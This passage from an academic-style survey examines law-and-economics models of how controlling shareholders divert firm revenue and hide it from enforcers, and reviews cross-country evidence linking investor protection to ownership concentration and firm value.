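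People who avoid creating evidence forget what they agreed and have to redo work. A good lie also takes a lot of work, because the liar has to check in advance everything that an investigator might check later. Sanchirico guesses that a successful liar spends at least as many hours on a lie as the investigator spends testing it. He admits that systematic evidence on the size of these burdens is scarce. Most of the burdens come from the limits of people's memory and attention and from the difficulty of getting employees to cooperate, so they should vary a lot with the offender's ability.

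A higher fine still deters an offender who can pay to hide, as Sanchirico shows using the envelope theorem. A rational offender already spends on hiding up to the point where another dollar saves him exactly a dollar in expected penalties. When the fine rises slightly, the extra hiding he buys therefore costs about as much as it saves him, so the offence becomes more expensive for him. How much more expensive depends on his remaining chance of getting caught. If that chance is 1 percent, adding a dollar to the fine raises his expected cost by one cent.

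In some later models, tougher enforcement does worse than this. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extends Malik's model by letting the effects of hiding and of public spending on detection depend on each other. He finds that the maximum fine is always best if offenders' hiding responds more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. Even so, harsher policies lead to fewer arrests and may lead to more crime. In a model of price-fixing by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), a higher fine leads cartels to hide more, which lowers the chance of detection and can make a larger overcharge worthwhile. They find this only where a leniency programme is in force, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a controlling shareholder who has no partner to confess first. These theoretical results show that more punishment can lead to more crime under certain conditions,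 but not how often those conditions hold.

### What skill at hiding is worth

A made-up example, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how the offender's skill changes the effect of a fine. Suppose the founder is considering one particular transaction that carries a fixed fine F. If he does nothing to hide it, his chance of getting caught is p₀. If he spends e on hiding, the chance falls to p₀·exp(−θe), where θ (theta) is his skill. His total cost is

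e + p₀F·exp(−θe).

He keeps spending until another dollar of hiding saves him only a dollar in expected fines, which happens when exp(−θe) = 1/(θp₀F). If θp₀F is less than 1, even the first dollar of hiding isn't worth buying, and he simply faces the expected fine, p₀F. If it is more than 1, his lowest total cost is

(1 + ln(θp₀F))/θ.

If the fine is $100,000 and p₀ is 0.5, the controller's expected fine is $50,000 when he doesn't hide the transaction. With amounts measured in thousands of dollars, θ = 1 means that each $1,000 he spends on hiding cuts his chance of getting caught by 63 percent. The same cut costs $10,000 at θ = 0.1 and $100 at θ = 10.

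| Skill (θ) | Spent on hiding | Chance of getting caught | Expected fine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $16,100 | 10% | $10,000 | $26,100 |
| 1 | $3,900 | 1% | $1,000 | $4,900 |
| 10 | $620 | 0.1% | $100 | $720 |

The most skilful founder spends the least on hiding diversion, so low spending doesn't show that a company has little to hide.

If the fine doubles to $200,000, a founder who can't hide the transaction pays an extra $50,000 on average. For a founder with θ = 1, the total cost rises by only about $700, from $4,900 to $5,600. He spends the whole $700 on hiding, which halves his chance of getting caught, so the authorities still collect $1,000 from him on average. For a founder with θ = 10, the doubled fine adds about $70.

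No realistic fine could make up for a large increase in skill. To make the transaction as costly for a founder with θ = 1 as it is for one with θ = 0.1, the fine would have to rise from $100,000 to about $158 trillion. Raising the initial chance of detection, p₀, has just as little effect, because the formula depends only on the product of p₀ and the fine.

The founder does even better if the company pays for the hiding, as companies often do. With a 40 percent stake, he bears 40 cents of each dollar spent. At θ = 1, he has the company spend $4,800 on hiding, compared with the $3,900 he would spend himself, and his own total cost falls from $4,900 to $2,300.

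### Hiding and the amount taken

The founder can also choose how much to divert while he hides it. In the earlier example, he has a 50 percent stake, revenue is $1 million and the fine is 4s². If he has a skill of θ = 1 and an initial chance of 0.5 of getting caught, his total cost includes hiding, the expected fine and the chance of having to return the money. Diverting $100,000 costs him about $4,800 and gains him $50,000 from the other shareholders, while diverting the whole $1 million costs him about $8,700 and gains him $500,000.

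When the controller can pay to hide his diversion, he takes all of the revenue, rather than the 6 percent he took without hiding. The marginal fine still rises with the amount he takes, but his marginal cost falls, because a larger theft justifies more spending on hiding, which lowers the expected fine on every dollar taken. In the earlier models, he stopped partway because each additional dollar was assumed to cost more to divert than the last, and that assumption no longer holds. Doubling the schedule of fines adds only about $640 to the cost of taking everything. He would still do best by taking everything even if it cost $100,000, rather than $1,000, to cut his chance of getting caught by 63 percent.

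This result depends on large thefts being as easy to hide as small ones, which may be roughly true of transfer pricing. It is less likely to hold when outsiders can compare the firm's profit with its competitors', since a machine-parts company that reports no profit in a good year will attract questions. If hiding gets harder fast enough as s rises, the marginal cost rises again and the founder stops short of full diversion. So whether he takes some or all of the profit may depend more on how the difficulty of hiding grows with the amount taken than on how the fine grows.

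### Punishing the cover-up

An obvious response is to punish concealment too. Stanley (1995) suggested a general additional penalty for concealing a crime. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act broadened the American definition of obstruction of justice, and the US Sentencing Commission then effectively doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction.

Sanchirico is sceptical of penalties for hiding evidence. A penalty for shredding documents discourages shredding, but it also gives anyone who still shreds them a reason to hide the fact. Punishing that second cover-up encourages a third, and so on. To discourage all of them, each cover-up would have to carry a heavier penalty than whatever it conceals. In practice, courts can hardly tell one cover-up from the next, and Sanchirico reads the federal sentencing guidelines as setting lower penalties for the later ones. Telling the jury to assume the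 worst about missing documents is also too light a sanction, because it only raises the chance of the original penalty, which is a smaller loss than the penalty itself.

He accepts that punishing cover-ups helps deter the original offence, because it makes hiding more expensive. But however heavy the penalty for hiding, the offender can choose not to hide and face the original fine, so in the example the transaction can never cost the founder more than $50,000 on average.

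Giving offenders a discount for confessing would avoid the waste of hiding. Robert Innes proposed setting the penalty for confessing slightly below what the offender would otherwise expect to lose. Sanchirico objects that some offenders hide better than others, and the authorities can't tell which. In the table, a founder who hides poorly (θ = 0.1) would pay up to $26,100 to settle, while one who hides well (θ = 10) would pay no more than $720. If the authorities charge $26,000, only the founder who hides poorly confesses. If they charge $700, both confess, but the one who hides poorly now faces almost no deterrent.

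Sanchirico would put more effort into making hiding less effective, by changing how investigators and courts gather evidence. In the example, this means lowering θ. Halving θ from 1 to 0.5 raises the founder's total cost from $4,900 to $8,400, while doubling the fine raises it to $5,600. But Sanchirico also warns that offenders may respond by trying harder to hide, and here the founder's spending on hiding rises from $3,900 to $6,400. To reduce this waste as well, a reform has to lower what the offender gains from the next dollar he spends on hiding.

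One method he describes is to question witnesses without letting them use notes, which makes a detailed false story hard to keep straight. Another is to give employees and accomplices a reason to keep secret copies of documents, which they can later trade for leniency.

Secret copies could lower θ, and they may also leave a risk that the founder can't remove by spending more on hiding. Suppose there is always a 2 percent chance that someone has kept a copy and will hand it over. A founder with θ = 10 then faces a total cost of about $2,700 instead of $720. The risk also makes fines effective again. Raising the fine from $100,000 to $1 million increases his cost from $2,700 to about $21,000, whereas without the risk his cost would rise only from $720 to $950. The risk disappears if he can divert the money and keep the false accounts by himself, because nobody else would have a copy to hand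 over.

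## Does weak investor protection make ownership more concentrated?

In the earlier sections the founder's stake was fixed, but in practice he decides how much of the company to sell. Buyers know that a founder with fewer shares will divert more, so they pay less for the shares. Shleifer and Wolfenzon model how many he sells once he takes this into account, and conclude that founders keep more of their companies where investors have less protection. Other models reach different conclusions, and the evidence is more divided than the early studies suggested.

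### How many shares the founder sells

Suppose the founder starts again with $1 million of savings and a project that turns each dollar into $1.20, so R = 1.2. Savers earn no interest elsewhere. He sells a fraction 1 − α of the cash flow, invests all his own money and everything the buyers pay him, and keeps control however little he owns. He then diverts a share s of the revenue, following the rule from the last section with the same fine, f = 4s².

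He keeps the diverted money only if the authorities don't catch him, so out of each dollar of revenue the buyers expect to receive

r = (1 − α)[1 − (1 − p)s].

They pay exactly what they expect to get back. If the firm invests I in total, they pay rRI, and the rest is the founder's own wealth, W. Therefore

I = W/(1 − rR).

The founder's profit is then

[R − 1 − p·f(s)·R]·I.

In this model, as in Jensen and Meckling's, buyers deduct the diversion they expect from the share price, so the controlling shareholder gets the project's whole profit and pays the whole expected fine. The only way he can make a promise of restraint believable in this model is to keep more shares.

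If the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, he does best by selling 44 percent of the cash flow. Without diversion, that part of the revenue would be worth $935,000, but buyers expect him to divert about 18 percent, so they pay $771,000. The firm invests $1.77 million and he makes $272,000. If he sold 60 percent instead, the firm could invest $2.21 million, but he would divert more and face a larger expected fine, and his profit would fall to $251,000.

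The next table repeats the calculation for other chances of getting caught. "Expected diversion" is (1 − p)s, the share of revenue he can expect to take and keep. The last column shows what expected diversion would be if he always kept a 56 percent stake.

| Chance of getting caught | Founder keeps | Raised from outsiders | Founder's profit | Expected diversion | The same, at a 56% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
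| 10% | 85% | $181,000 | $220,000 | 15% | 45% |
| 20% | 56% | $771,000 | $272,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 25% | 25% | $2,430,000 | $363,000 | 21% | 12% |

Shleifer and Wolfenzon prove generally, under their assumptions, that better protection leads the founder to keep a smaller stake, raise more money and build a larger firm. Selling another share always tempts him to divert more, but the increase is smaller when protection is better. As he sells, the expected fine therefore rises more slowly and the share price falls more slowly. This argument relies on the assumption behind H4, that the marginal fine doesn't steepen too fast.

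More firms also go public when investor protection is stronger. The founder would make $200,000 if he sold no shares, so he gains only $20,000 by listing when the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. A $30,000 listing fee would keep his firm private in that case but not in the other two. Data on listed companies would then leave out the firms with the most concentrated ownership.

The rows could equally describe three founders in one country who differ in how well they hide diversion. If buyers know how skilled each founder is, the best hider raises the least money and makes the smallest profit. His skill benefits him only after he has sold the shares, or if the buyers don't know about it.

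Whether a founder wants better laws also depends on whether he has already sold shares. If he has, he loses when protection unexpectedly improves, because the price he received allowed for diversion and he now can't divert as much. A founder who hasn't yet sold gains if capital moves freely between countries. In a closed economy, better protection leads each founder with a profitable project to seek more outside money from the same savers. This raises the interest rate and leaves founders with barely profitable projects worse off. The higher rate also narrows the differences in ownership between countries, and could remove them if the supply of savings hardly responds to the rate.

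### When a smaller stake undoes the better law

The last two columns of the table show that a higher chance of getting caught sharply reduces diversion if the founder's stake is fixed. But if he can choose his stake, he sells so many more shares that expected diversion rises from 15 percent to 21 percent.

Shleifer and Wolfenzon recognise that this can happen, and state a condition that rules it out. Expected diversion falls as protection improves if

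(1 − α)(1 − p)/p

falls as p rises. (The inequality printed in their paper points the other way, but their explanation of it requires this version.) Since p/(1 − p) is the odds of getting caught, the condition means that the fraction of the firm he sells must grow proportionally less than those odds. In the example, raising p from 10 to 20 percent multiplies the odds by 2.25, but the fraction he sells goes from 15 to 44 percent, which is almost three times as much.

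The same failure occurs with any fine proportional to s², s³ or a higher power of s, if the interest rate is fixed. Solving for the founder's best choice shows that expected diversion rises with protection as long as he still has shares to sell. In the example he runs out at p = 27 percent, and beyond that better protection does reduce diversion. Shleifer and Wolfenzon also show that diversion must be low when detection is nearly certain. But the condition is demanding, and several of their predictions depend on it. Without it, better-protected countries need not have higher dividends or a higher Tobin's q, except when comparing firms whose controllers hold equal stakes.

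Larraín and Tapia (2012), in *Controlling Shareholders and Firm Value*, derive the link between weak protection and concentrated ownership from a model without fines. The controller can take a fixed fraction of the firm's capital, leaving everyone else with nothing, and go unpunished. Outsiders therefore lend or invest only up to the point where he gains as much by paying them as by stealing. If the founder with $1 million could steal half the capital, he could raise $2.33 million from outsiders, and his own money would make up 30 percent of the firm's capital. If better law reduced what he could steal to 40 percent, he could raise $4 million and his part would fall to 20 percent. Nobody steals in this model, because outsiders never invest enough to make theft worthwhile. The founder's stake has to be large enough to keep him from stealing, whereas Shleifer and Wolfenzon's founder diverts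 something whenever he has sold any shares.

### A legal cap and an outside monitor

Burkart and Panunzi (2006), in *Agency conflicts, ownership concentration, and legal shareholder protection*, reach a different conclusion by changing who owns the large stake. In their model, a hired manager runs the firm and diverts revenue, while the large shareholder is an outsider who monitors him. Diversion wastes nothing, so no rising cost makes the manager stop partway. Instead, the law caps the share of revenue he can take, monitoring lowers that cap further, and he always takes the maximum.

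Shareholders don't want to stop all diversion by the manager, because the money he diverts is also his reward for finding a good project. If they monitor too closely, he makes no effort and there is no revenue. They can limit monitoring by keeping the large shareholder's block small, since a shareholder with a smaller stake has less reason to monitor.

Burkart and Panunzi give an example with simple formulas. Suppose the project is expected to bring in $900,000, and the manager will look for it only if he can expect at least $300,000 for himself. Preventing the manager from taking a fraction m of what the law allows costs the large shareholder m²/2 million dollars. The large shareholder's stake that is best for shareholders as a whole then varies with the legal cap on what the manager can take, as follows.

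| Legal cap | Manager could take | Monitoring blocks | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $900,000 | 67% | 74% |
| 67% | $600,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | $450,000 | 33% | 74% |
| 40% | $360,000 | 17% | 46% |
| 33% | $300,000 | 0% | 0% |

The manager ends up with $300,000 in every row. If the cap falls below 33 percent, shareholders have to pay him a bonus to make up the difference.

As the law improves, from the top row to the bottom, the block first grows and then shrinks. A tighter cap reduces the need for monitoring, which calls for a smaller block. But it also reduces what the large shareholder gains from monitoring, so he needs a bigger block to do the same amount. The weaker incentive has the larger effect between caps of 100 and 67 percent, and the reduced need for monitoring has the larger effect below 67 percent.

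This only happens with laws that take the place of monitoring, such as a rule forcing companies to pay out part of their earnings as dividends. Disclosure rules and accounting standards make monitoring easier, and strengthening them always makes the block smaller, because there is less diversion to stop and each share gives its owner more reason to stop it. The model therefore predicts that different kinds of investor protection can have opposite effects on ownership, so an index that adds them together may show no effect.

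Burkart and Panunzi also let the large shareholder share the diverted money with the manager. His monitoring then only improves his bargaining position, and small shareholders get no more than the law guarantees them, but better protection can still make his block larger or smaller. If diversion also wastes money, better law can hurt small shareholders, since it can shrink the block so much that the large shareholder agrees to more diversion than before. The same problem arises in Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model when their condition fails.

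Burkart and Panunzi describe a model by Stepanov in which the outside block is largest when investor protection is either very weak or very strong. Depending on the assumptions, then, ownership concentration in theoretical models can fall as protection improves, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### Shares that bring the power to divert

In all these models, a larger stake makes a controller take less. But it may also give him more power, since more shares usually bring more votes. Basak, Chabakauri and Yavuz (2018), in *Investor Protection and Asset Prices*, model both effects together. They argue that a larger stake helps a controller fill the board with allies, fend off takeovers and discourage other large shareholders who might oppose him.

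Their controller pays the quadratic cost of diversion, ½ks², and also faces a legal cap that loosens as he buys shares. He can divert at most λα, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the law is stricter. He therefore takes whichever is smaller, the amount he wants or the amount he can get away with:

s = min[λα, (1 − α)/k].

With k = 2, the shares of profit he diverts are these:

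| Stake (α) | No cap | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Diversion rises with the founder's stake α until α = 1/(1 + λk), which is 50 percent when λ = 0.5, and then falls. A founder with 40 percent diverts more if he buys another 10 percent, which is the reverse of H2. A founder with 70 percent diverts the same amount under either legal cap, because the cost of diversion keeps the amount below both caps.

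The controller in this model trades his shares continually. Under imperfect protection, he borrows to hold more shares than he would if diversion were impossible, because shares give him both dividends and the ability to divert. But making the law a little stricter doesn't always reduce his stake. A stricter cap gives him a reason to hold fewer shares, because power over the firm is less valuable, but also a reason to buy more, because the cap restricts him over a wider range of stakes. When λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the stake at which the cap stops restricting him rises from 50 to 67 percent.

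The models of Basak and colleagues and of Shleifer and Wolfenzon can both explain concentrated ownership where investor protection is weak, but they differ in what a large stake means for outside shareholders. In Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model, the founder keeps a large stake because buyers won't pay enough for the shares, and that stake protects outside shareholders. In Basak and colleagues' model, the controlling shareholder may have bought the stake in order to take more from them. Distinguishing these explanations would take more than ownership data. It would require evidence on how diversion or firm value changes as the controlling shareholder's stake grows, especially when the stake is small.

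### Keeping the votes without the dividends

Shleifer and Wolfenzon assume that the founder stays in control however many shares he sells. Bebchuk (1999), in *A Rent-Protection Theory of Corporate Ownership and Control*, explains why he might want to. When a company goes public, its owner can keep enough votes to lock in control or spread the votes among many shareholders. If whoever has control can divert only a little, nobody will go to much trouble to get it. If he can divert a lot, a rival has reason to buy up scattered votes and do the diverting himself, so the founder keeps control to prevent this. Locking in control also lets the original shareholders capture more of the gain if they later sell control to someone who would run the firm better.

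Bebchuk concludes that listed companies will tend to have a controlling shareholder in countries where private benefits are large. This claim is about votes and implies very little about the founder's cash-flow stake, α. He could keep 60 percent of the votes but only 5 percent of the dividends. Bebchuk predicts that companies will separate votes from dividends when they have a controlling shareholder but not when ownership is dispersed. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, discuss three ways to separate them. The two theories are compatible, since Bebchuk's explains why the founder keeps control and Shleifer and Wolfenzon's explains how much of the cash flow a founder in control will sell.

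A founder may also want control for reasons other than diversion. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, in the Yale Law Journal, argues that entrepreneurs value control because it lets them pursue a strategy they believe in even if investors don't. Such a founder would keep the votes even under perfect investor protection. *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (2024) points out that some of the richest football clubs in the world, including Real Madrid and Barcelona, belong to their fans and have no controlling shareholder, although running one presumably brings a good deal of prestige. These clubs count against a general claim that large private benefits produce a single owner. They are less relevant to Bebchuk's argument, which concerns a founder who takes a company public and chooses which votes to sell.

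### What the ownership data show

The evidence linking law to ownership began with *Law and finance* (1998), in which La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues compared legal rules in 49 countries. They found that the largest public companies have more concentrated ownership where investors have less protection. Shleifer and Wolfenzon built their model partly to explain this.

Burkart and Panunzi's account fits some of the 1998 data better. As they point out, ownership is less concentrated in countries with better accounting standards but more concentrated in countries with mandatory dividends. Both rules make diversion harder, so Shleifer and Wolfenzon would expect both to reduce concentration. Burkart and Panunzi can explain the difference, because accounting standards help a monitor and mandatory dividends leave him less to protect. However, mandatory dividends are common in countries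 whose law descends from the French civil code, which generally protects investors least in other ways, so the link with concentration may reflect other features of those countries.

Holderness (2016), in *Law and Ownership Reexamined*, argues that the correlation between weak investor protection and concentrated ownership comes from using country averages. Averages hide the variation within each country and prevent researchers from adjusting for each firm's size. They can also give one firm a thousand times the weight of another, depending on how many firms the database has from each country. Holderness instead used firm-level data from 32 countries, covering about 8,000 firms according to a later study. None of his sixteen measures of legal protection had a reliable relationship with ownership concentration. About half were associated with higher concentration and half with lower, and the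 few that were weakly significant at first lost their significance in further tests.

This result is less precise than the thousands of firms in the sample suggest, because laws differ between countries and the sample covers only 32. It could therefore miss a modest effect. But if there were a modest negative effect, most of the estimates should have been negative, and they weren't. The finding of no relationship counts against Shleifer and Wolfenzon's prediction that better protection always reduces concentration. It is compatible with Burkart and Panunzi's model but gives it little support, because that model allows the relationship to go either way.

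Holderness also objects that the theories treat large shareholders as outsiders who monitor the manager, when most large shareholders around the world are managers themselves. Burkart and Panunzi reply that a family that chairs the board is still separate from the chief executive. In 1976, for example, Fiat's chief executive, De Benedetti, tried to take control of the company from the Agnelli family, one of whom chaired the board. But that is one case, and Burkart and Panunzi also report that managers and their families were the largest shareholders in about two-thirds of 1,300 companies in eight East Asian economies. They accept that their model doesn't apply to such firms.

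His other objection is that if large shareholders are insiders who take from the firm, the firm's value should fall as ownership becomes more concentrated, and in most countries it doesn't. This objection doesn't apply to Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model, where the founder takes less when he owns more, so firm value should rise with his stake. It would be a problem for a theory in which insiders buy shares only to gain the power to divert.

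Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019), in *Corporate Control around the World*, revisited the question with far more data, tracing the ultimate owners of 42,720 listed firms in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012. They did this partly by hand and partly by matching names to identify members of the same family. Their main measure counts a firm as controlled if one shareholder has more than 20 percent of the votes. Controlled firms are most common in countries with French civil law and least common in countries with common law. The pattern appears among large, medium-sized and small firms and among young and old ones, which answers the concern that earlier results merely reflected which firms were sampled.

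They then looked at particular laws and found that dispersed ownership is strongly associated with shareholders' rights to take legal action against self-dealing managers, but not with creditors' rights, and only weakly with the speed of the courts. This supports the idea that protection against diversion in particular is related to who controls companies. Because they measured votes, their evidence fits Bebchuk's theory most directly. It is a weaker test of Shleifer and Wolfenzon's, since a founder with 60 percent of the votes counts as a controller whether he gets 55 percent of the dividends or 5 percent.

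Labour law was just as strongly related to corporate control. Countries with strict rules on dismissal and overtime, and with powerful unions, have more firms with a controlling shareholder. Some political theories explain this by an alliance between controlling owners and workers at the expense of outside shareholders. Aminadav and Papaioannou warn that comparisons across countries can't establish causes. The same political history could have produced the strict labour law, the weak shareholder rights and the powerful families. If so, changing shareholder rights alone might have little effect on ownership.

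Studies that follow firms over time get around some of these differences between countries. Foley and Greenwood tracked 2,700 firms in 34 countries and, as Aminadav and Papaioannou report, found that ownership spreads out after listing where investors have strong protection. Franks and colleagues found that ownership becomes more dispersed as firms age in Britain, but not in France, Germany or Italy. The founder in Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model sells only once, but a founder who sold in stages would plausibly produce this pattern. Britain's history fits their model less well. An earlier version of Aminadav and Papaioannou's paper (2016) cites evidence that British ownership was already widely dispersed during periods of the twentieth century when the law protected investors poorly.

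Changes in the law should be the most informative evidence, and this evidence mostly goes against the prediction. Holderness looked at several countries that had strengthened investor protection and found that ownership became more concentrated in most of them and less concentrated in none. Burkart and Panunzi cite Eastern and Central Europe, where legal protection rose during the 1990s from far below the world average to near the level of a typical common-law country, while large shareholders in Russia, Poland, Estonia and Slovakia increased their holdings. However, mass privatisation had just spread shares among the public, so these holdings would probably have grown under any law.

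Reforms may also take a long time to change ownership. In Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model, the founder chooses his stake when the firm goes public, so a new law affects only the stakes of later founders. Burkart and Panunzi give another reason for delay. If small shareholders know that a larger block will improve monitoring and raise the share price, they won't sell for less than the higher price, so the large shareholder gains nothing by buying.

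Italy provides a longer record. Aganin and Volpin, in *The History of Corporate Ownership in Italy*, collected data on every company traded on the Milan Stock Exchange in the twentieth century. Legal protection improved after the Second World War, most of all in 1998, when a single reform raised Italy's score on a standard index of shareholder rights from 1 to 5 out of 6. Burkart and Panunzi give these averages for the largest shareholder:

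| Year | Votes | Cash-flow stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 45% | 40% |
| 1987 | 55% | 42% |
| 2000 | 47% | 51% |

The votes rose and then fell, a pattern that Burkart and Panunzi's model can produce as the law improves. They also regard the rise in the cash-flow stake after 1987 as suggestive support for their theory. But the figures combine the holdings of managers and outside investors, and the model covers only the outsiders. For Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model, the relevant column is the cash-flow stake, which moves in the opposite direction to their prediction throughout.

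Bebchuk's theory fits the last two rows fairly well. In 1987 the largest shareholder's share of the votes exceeded its share of the dividends by 13 percentage points, and by 2000 the gap had disappeared. If the 1998 reform made control less profitable, owners had less reason to hold votes beyond their share of the dividends. But the reform was only two years old in 2000, and there are no data between 1987 and 2000, so the gap could have disappeared before the reform. Aganin and Volpin prefer a political explanation.

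## Do firm values respond to protection and ownership as the models predict?

Share prices give more direct evidence of diversion than ownership does, because investors should pay less for shares when they expect more diversion. La Porta and colleagues used this relationship to test the four predictions of their model. Tobin's q should be higher where the law protects investors better (H1), where the controller has a larger cash-flow stake (H2) and where the firm has better investment opportunities (H3). The stake should affect q less where protection is good (H4).

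### The test in 27 countries

The sample consists of the 20 largest firms in each of 27 wealthy countries (19 in Israel), counting only firms with a shareholder who had more than 10 percent of the votes. It excludes banks and subsidiaries of foreign companies. Most of the data come from 1995 and 1996. Choosing large firms makes an effect of the law harder to find, because press attention, foreign shareholders and foreign stock exchanges may restrain their controlling shareholders in any country.

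The tests use two measures of investor protection, k. The first is whether a country's company law comes from English common law or from civil law. The second, the anti-director rights index, gives a country one point for each of six rules that protect shareholders against directors, such as allowing shareholders to vote by mail. Past sales growth serves as the measure of investment opportunities.

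The median q was 1.37 in the typical common-law country and 1.20 in the typical civil-law country, a gap that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But the two groups overlap a good deal. Hong Kong scored 5 on the index and had a median q of 1.16, while the Netherlands scored 2 and had a median of 1.74. When La Porta and colleagues divided the countries by index score instead of legal origin, the gap between the medians was no longer significant.

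Sales also grew faster in the common-law countries, so better opportunities could explain part of the gap. The regression in the next table accounts for sales growth and the controller's stake.

| Prediction | Estimated effect on q | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| H1: protection | 0.28 higher under common law | 5 percent level |
| H2: stake | 0.026 higher for 10 more points of stake, under civil law | 10 percent level |
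| H3: opportunities | 0.08 higher for 10 more points of annual sales growth | 1 percent level |
| H4: stake matters less under good protection | 0.016 instead of 0.026 under common law | Not significant |

These results support H3 clearly, H1 moderately and H2 weakly. They don't establish H4. The estimate for H4 has the predicted sign in every version of the regression but is never statistically significant. La Porta and colleagues conclude that a larger stake raises value "especially in countries with poor investor protection", which is more than their estimates can support. As explained earlier, H4 also depends on a particular cost function, so the theory would be only slightly weakened if H4 were false.

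The gap of 0.28 applies to a controller with no cash-flow stake. At the sample's average stake of 29 percent, the same regression gives a gap of 0.26. The choice of stake matters more for the index. Its effect is significant at the 5 percent level for a controller with no stake, but when La Porta and colleagues estimated it around the average stake in each country, it was about a third smaller and not significant even at the 10 percent level.

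The estimated effect of the stake is small even where protection is poor. If the founder of the machine-parts company raised his stake from 40 to 50 percent under civil law, the regression implies that q would rise by less than 0.03. In the quadratic model with k = 2 and R = 1.2, it would rise by 0.06. (La Porta and colleagues report somewhat larger effects using the index: 0.05 at a score of 2 and 0.03 at a score of 4. Their printed coefficients give 0.03 and 0.01.)

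The model also makes a sharper prediction, which La Porta and colleagues didn't discuss. A sole owner takes nothing under any law, so the gap between the legal systems should close as the controller's stake approaches 100 percent. In the regression above, the gap is still 0.19 at that point. When they compared each firm with others in its industry, the gap started at 0.26 and closed almost completely. The second result fits the prediction, but both estimates are so imprecise that the data are compatible with a gap that closes completely and with one that doesn't close at all.

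The regressions explain less than 9 percent of the variation in q between firms. This is consistent with the theory, since share prices depend on many things besides diversion, but with so much variation unexplained, some other difference between countries could account for the result. Support for H1 also depends on what else the regression includes. When La Porta and colleagues controlled for firm size, the common-law effect was no longer significant, although the index remained significant in combination with the stake. When they included both legal origin and the index, neither was significant, probably because they overlap so much.

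La Porta and colleagues also considered whether shares are cheaper in civil-law countries only because they are harder to sell. If so, firms there should gain most from listing in the United States. But a US listing was associated with a slightly higher q for common-law firms and no difference in q for civil-law firms.

### Separating the stake from the votes

The estimated effect of the controller's stake may be too low, because controllers with larger stakes usually also have more votes. To separate the effects of votes and stakes, researchers need firms where the two differ widely, and East Asia has many.

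Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, studied 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies in 1996, the year before the financial crisis. They traced each company's owners through pyramids of other companies and measured a family's control by the smallest holding in the chain. They measured each firm's value by the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets, which is close to Tobin's q.

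The ratio rises by about 0.07 for each 10 percentage points of cash-flow stake and falls by about 0.10 for each 10 points by which control exceeds the stake. Both results are significant at the 1 percent level. The founder of the machine-parts company has 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the dividends, a gap of 20 points. These estimates imply that the ratio would be 0.2 lower for his company than for one whose founder had 40 percent of both. The average firm in the sample had a ratio of about 1.4.

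This is better support for H2 than La Porta and colleagues found. It also goes beyond their model, in which the controller already has complete power, so extra votes don't benefit him. If extra votes lower a firm's value at a given stake, they presumably make diversion easier, as in the model of Basak and colleagues, where more shares loosen the legal cap. La Porta and colleagues had added the same gap to their regression and found no significant effect. Their sample had larger firms and richer countries, so the gap may matter only where other restraints are weak.

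The pattern is also less regular than the two estimates suggest. Firms with a gap of 11 to 15 points were worth more on average than firms with a gap of 1 to 10 points, and value fell steadily only at gaps above 15 points. When Claessens and colleagues tested pyramids, cross-holdings and shares with extra votes separately, each was associated with lower firm value, but none of the effects was significant.

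Diversion is a more convincing explanation because the gap's effect depended on the type of owner. The gap lowered value clearly in family-controlled firms and somewhat in state-controlled ones, but it had no significant effect when the largest owner was a bank or company without a controlling shareholder of its own. A family can keep what it takes from a firm, but Claessens and colleagues point out that the managers of a widely held bank have fewer ways to divert the benefits to themselves.

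The ownership data cover only listed companies, which is a serious gap. In 1996, only 16 of the Hyundai group's 46 companies were listed, and only 14 of Samsung's 55. A family could hold much more of a company through unlisted affiliates than the records show. Claessens and colleagues expect the missing data to make the effects look smaller than they are, but the bias could go in either direction if hidden holdings are larger in some kinds of firm than in others.

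We also can't learn from the comparison why some firms ended up in pyramids. A family might put its slow-growing businesses at the bottom of a pyramid and own its best business directly. Firms with a wide gap would then be worth less even if nobody diverted anything. Claessens and colleagues allow for sales growth, investment, age, size and industry, but a family may know more about a firm's prospects than these figures show.

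### What happened in the crisis

The Asian crisis of 1997–98 gave researchers a way to address this objection. A firm that was always mediocre should have had a low share price before the crisis. If a firm's controller diverted more once prospects worsened, its share price should have fallen further than other firms' prices.

*Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, by Lemmon and Lins, tests the models' prediction on about 800 firms in eight East Asian countries. During the East Asian financial crisis, share returns were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in firms whose managers had a high level of control and a smaller claim on the dividends. Their working paper reports that Tobin's q fell 12 percent more in the firms where minority shareholders were most exposed. Before the crisis, firms with a gap between votes and dividends had performed no differently from the rest.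 The results held when Lemmon and Lins allowed for country, industry and measures of risk.

This is some of the best evidence that investors price the risk of diversion, because permanent differences between firms can't explain it. It is less direct evidence for H2, because in the model where the founder takes money before the firm invests it, a smaller stake doesn't generally lead to a larger fall. In the earlier example with m = 50, the amount left for shareholders falls by 58 percent if the founder has a 40 percent stake, but by only 55 percent if he has a 20 percent stake. The founder with the smaller stake was already taking more before the crisis, so he has less reason to change. If theft is twice as easy, with m = 100, the fall is 75 percent for either stake. The model therefore fits the evidence best if a large gap between votes and dividends makes diversion easier as well as more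 tempting.

Bae and colleagues also studied the recovery. Asian firms with weaker governance lost more value in the crisis and then regained more afterwards, as the early-theft model predicts. Firms that were simply riskier, for example because they had more debt, would show the same pattern, so the rebound alone doesn't confirm the model. But it is evidence against the idea that these firms were just bad businesses that the crisis exposed.

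The country-level evidence has held up less well. Johnson and colleagues linked the falls in currencies and stock markets to weak governance, but one of their measures, the anti-director rights index, turned out to contain many errors.

### Errors in the index

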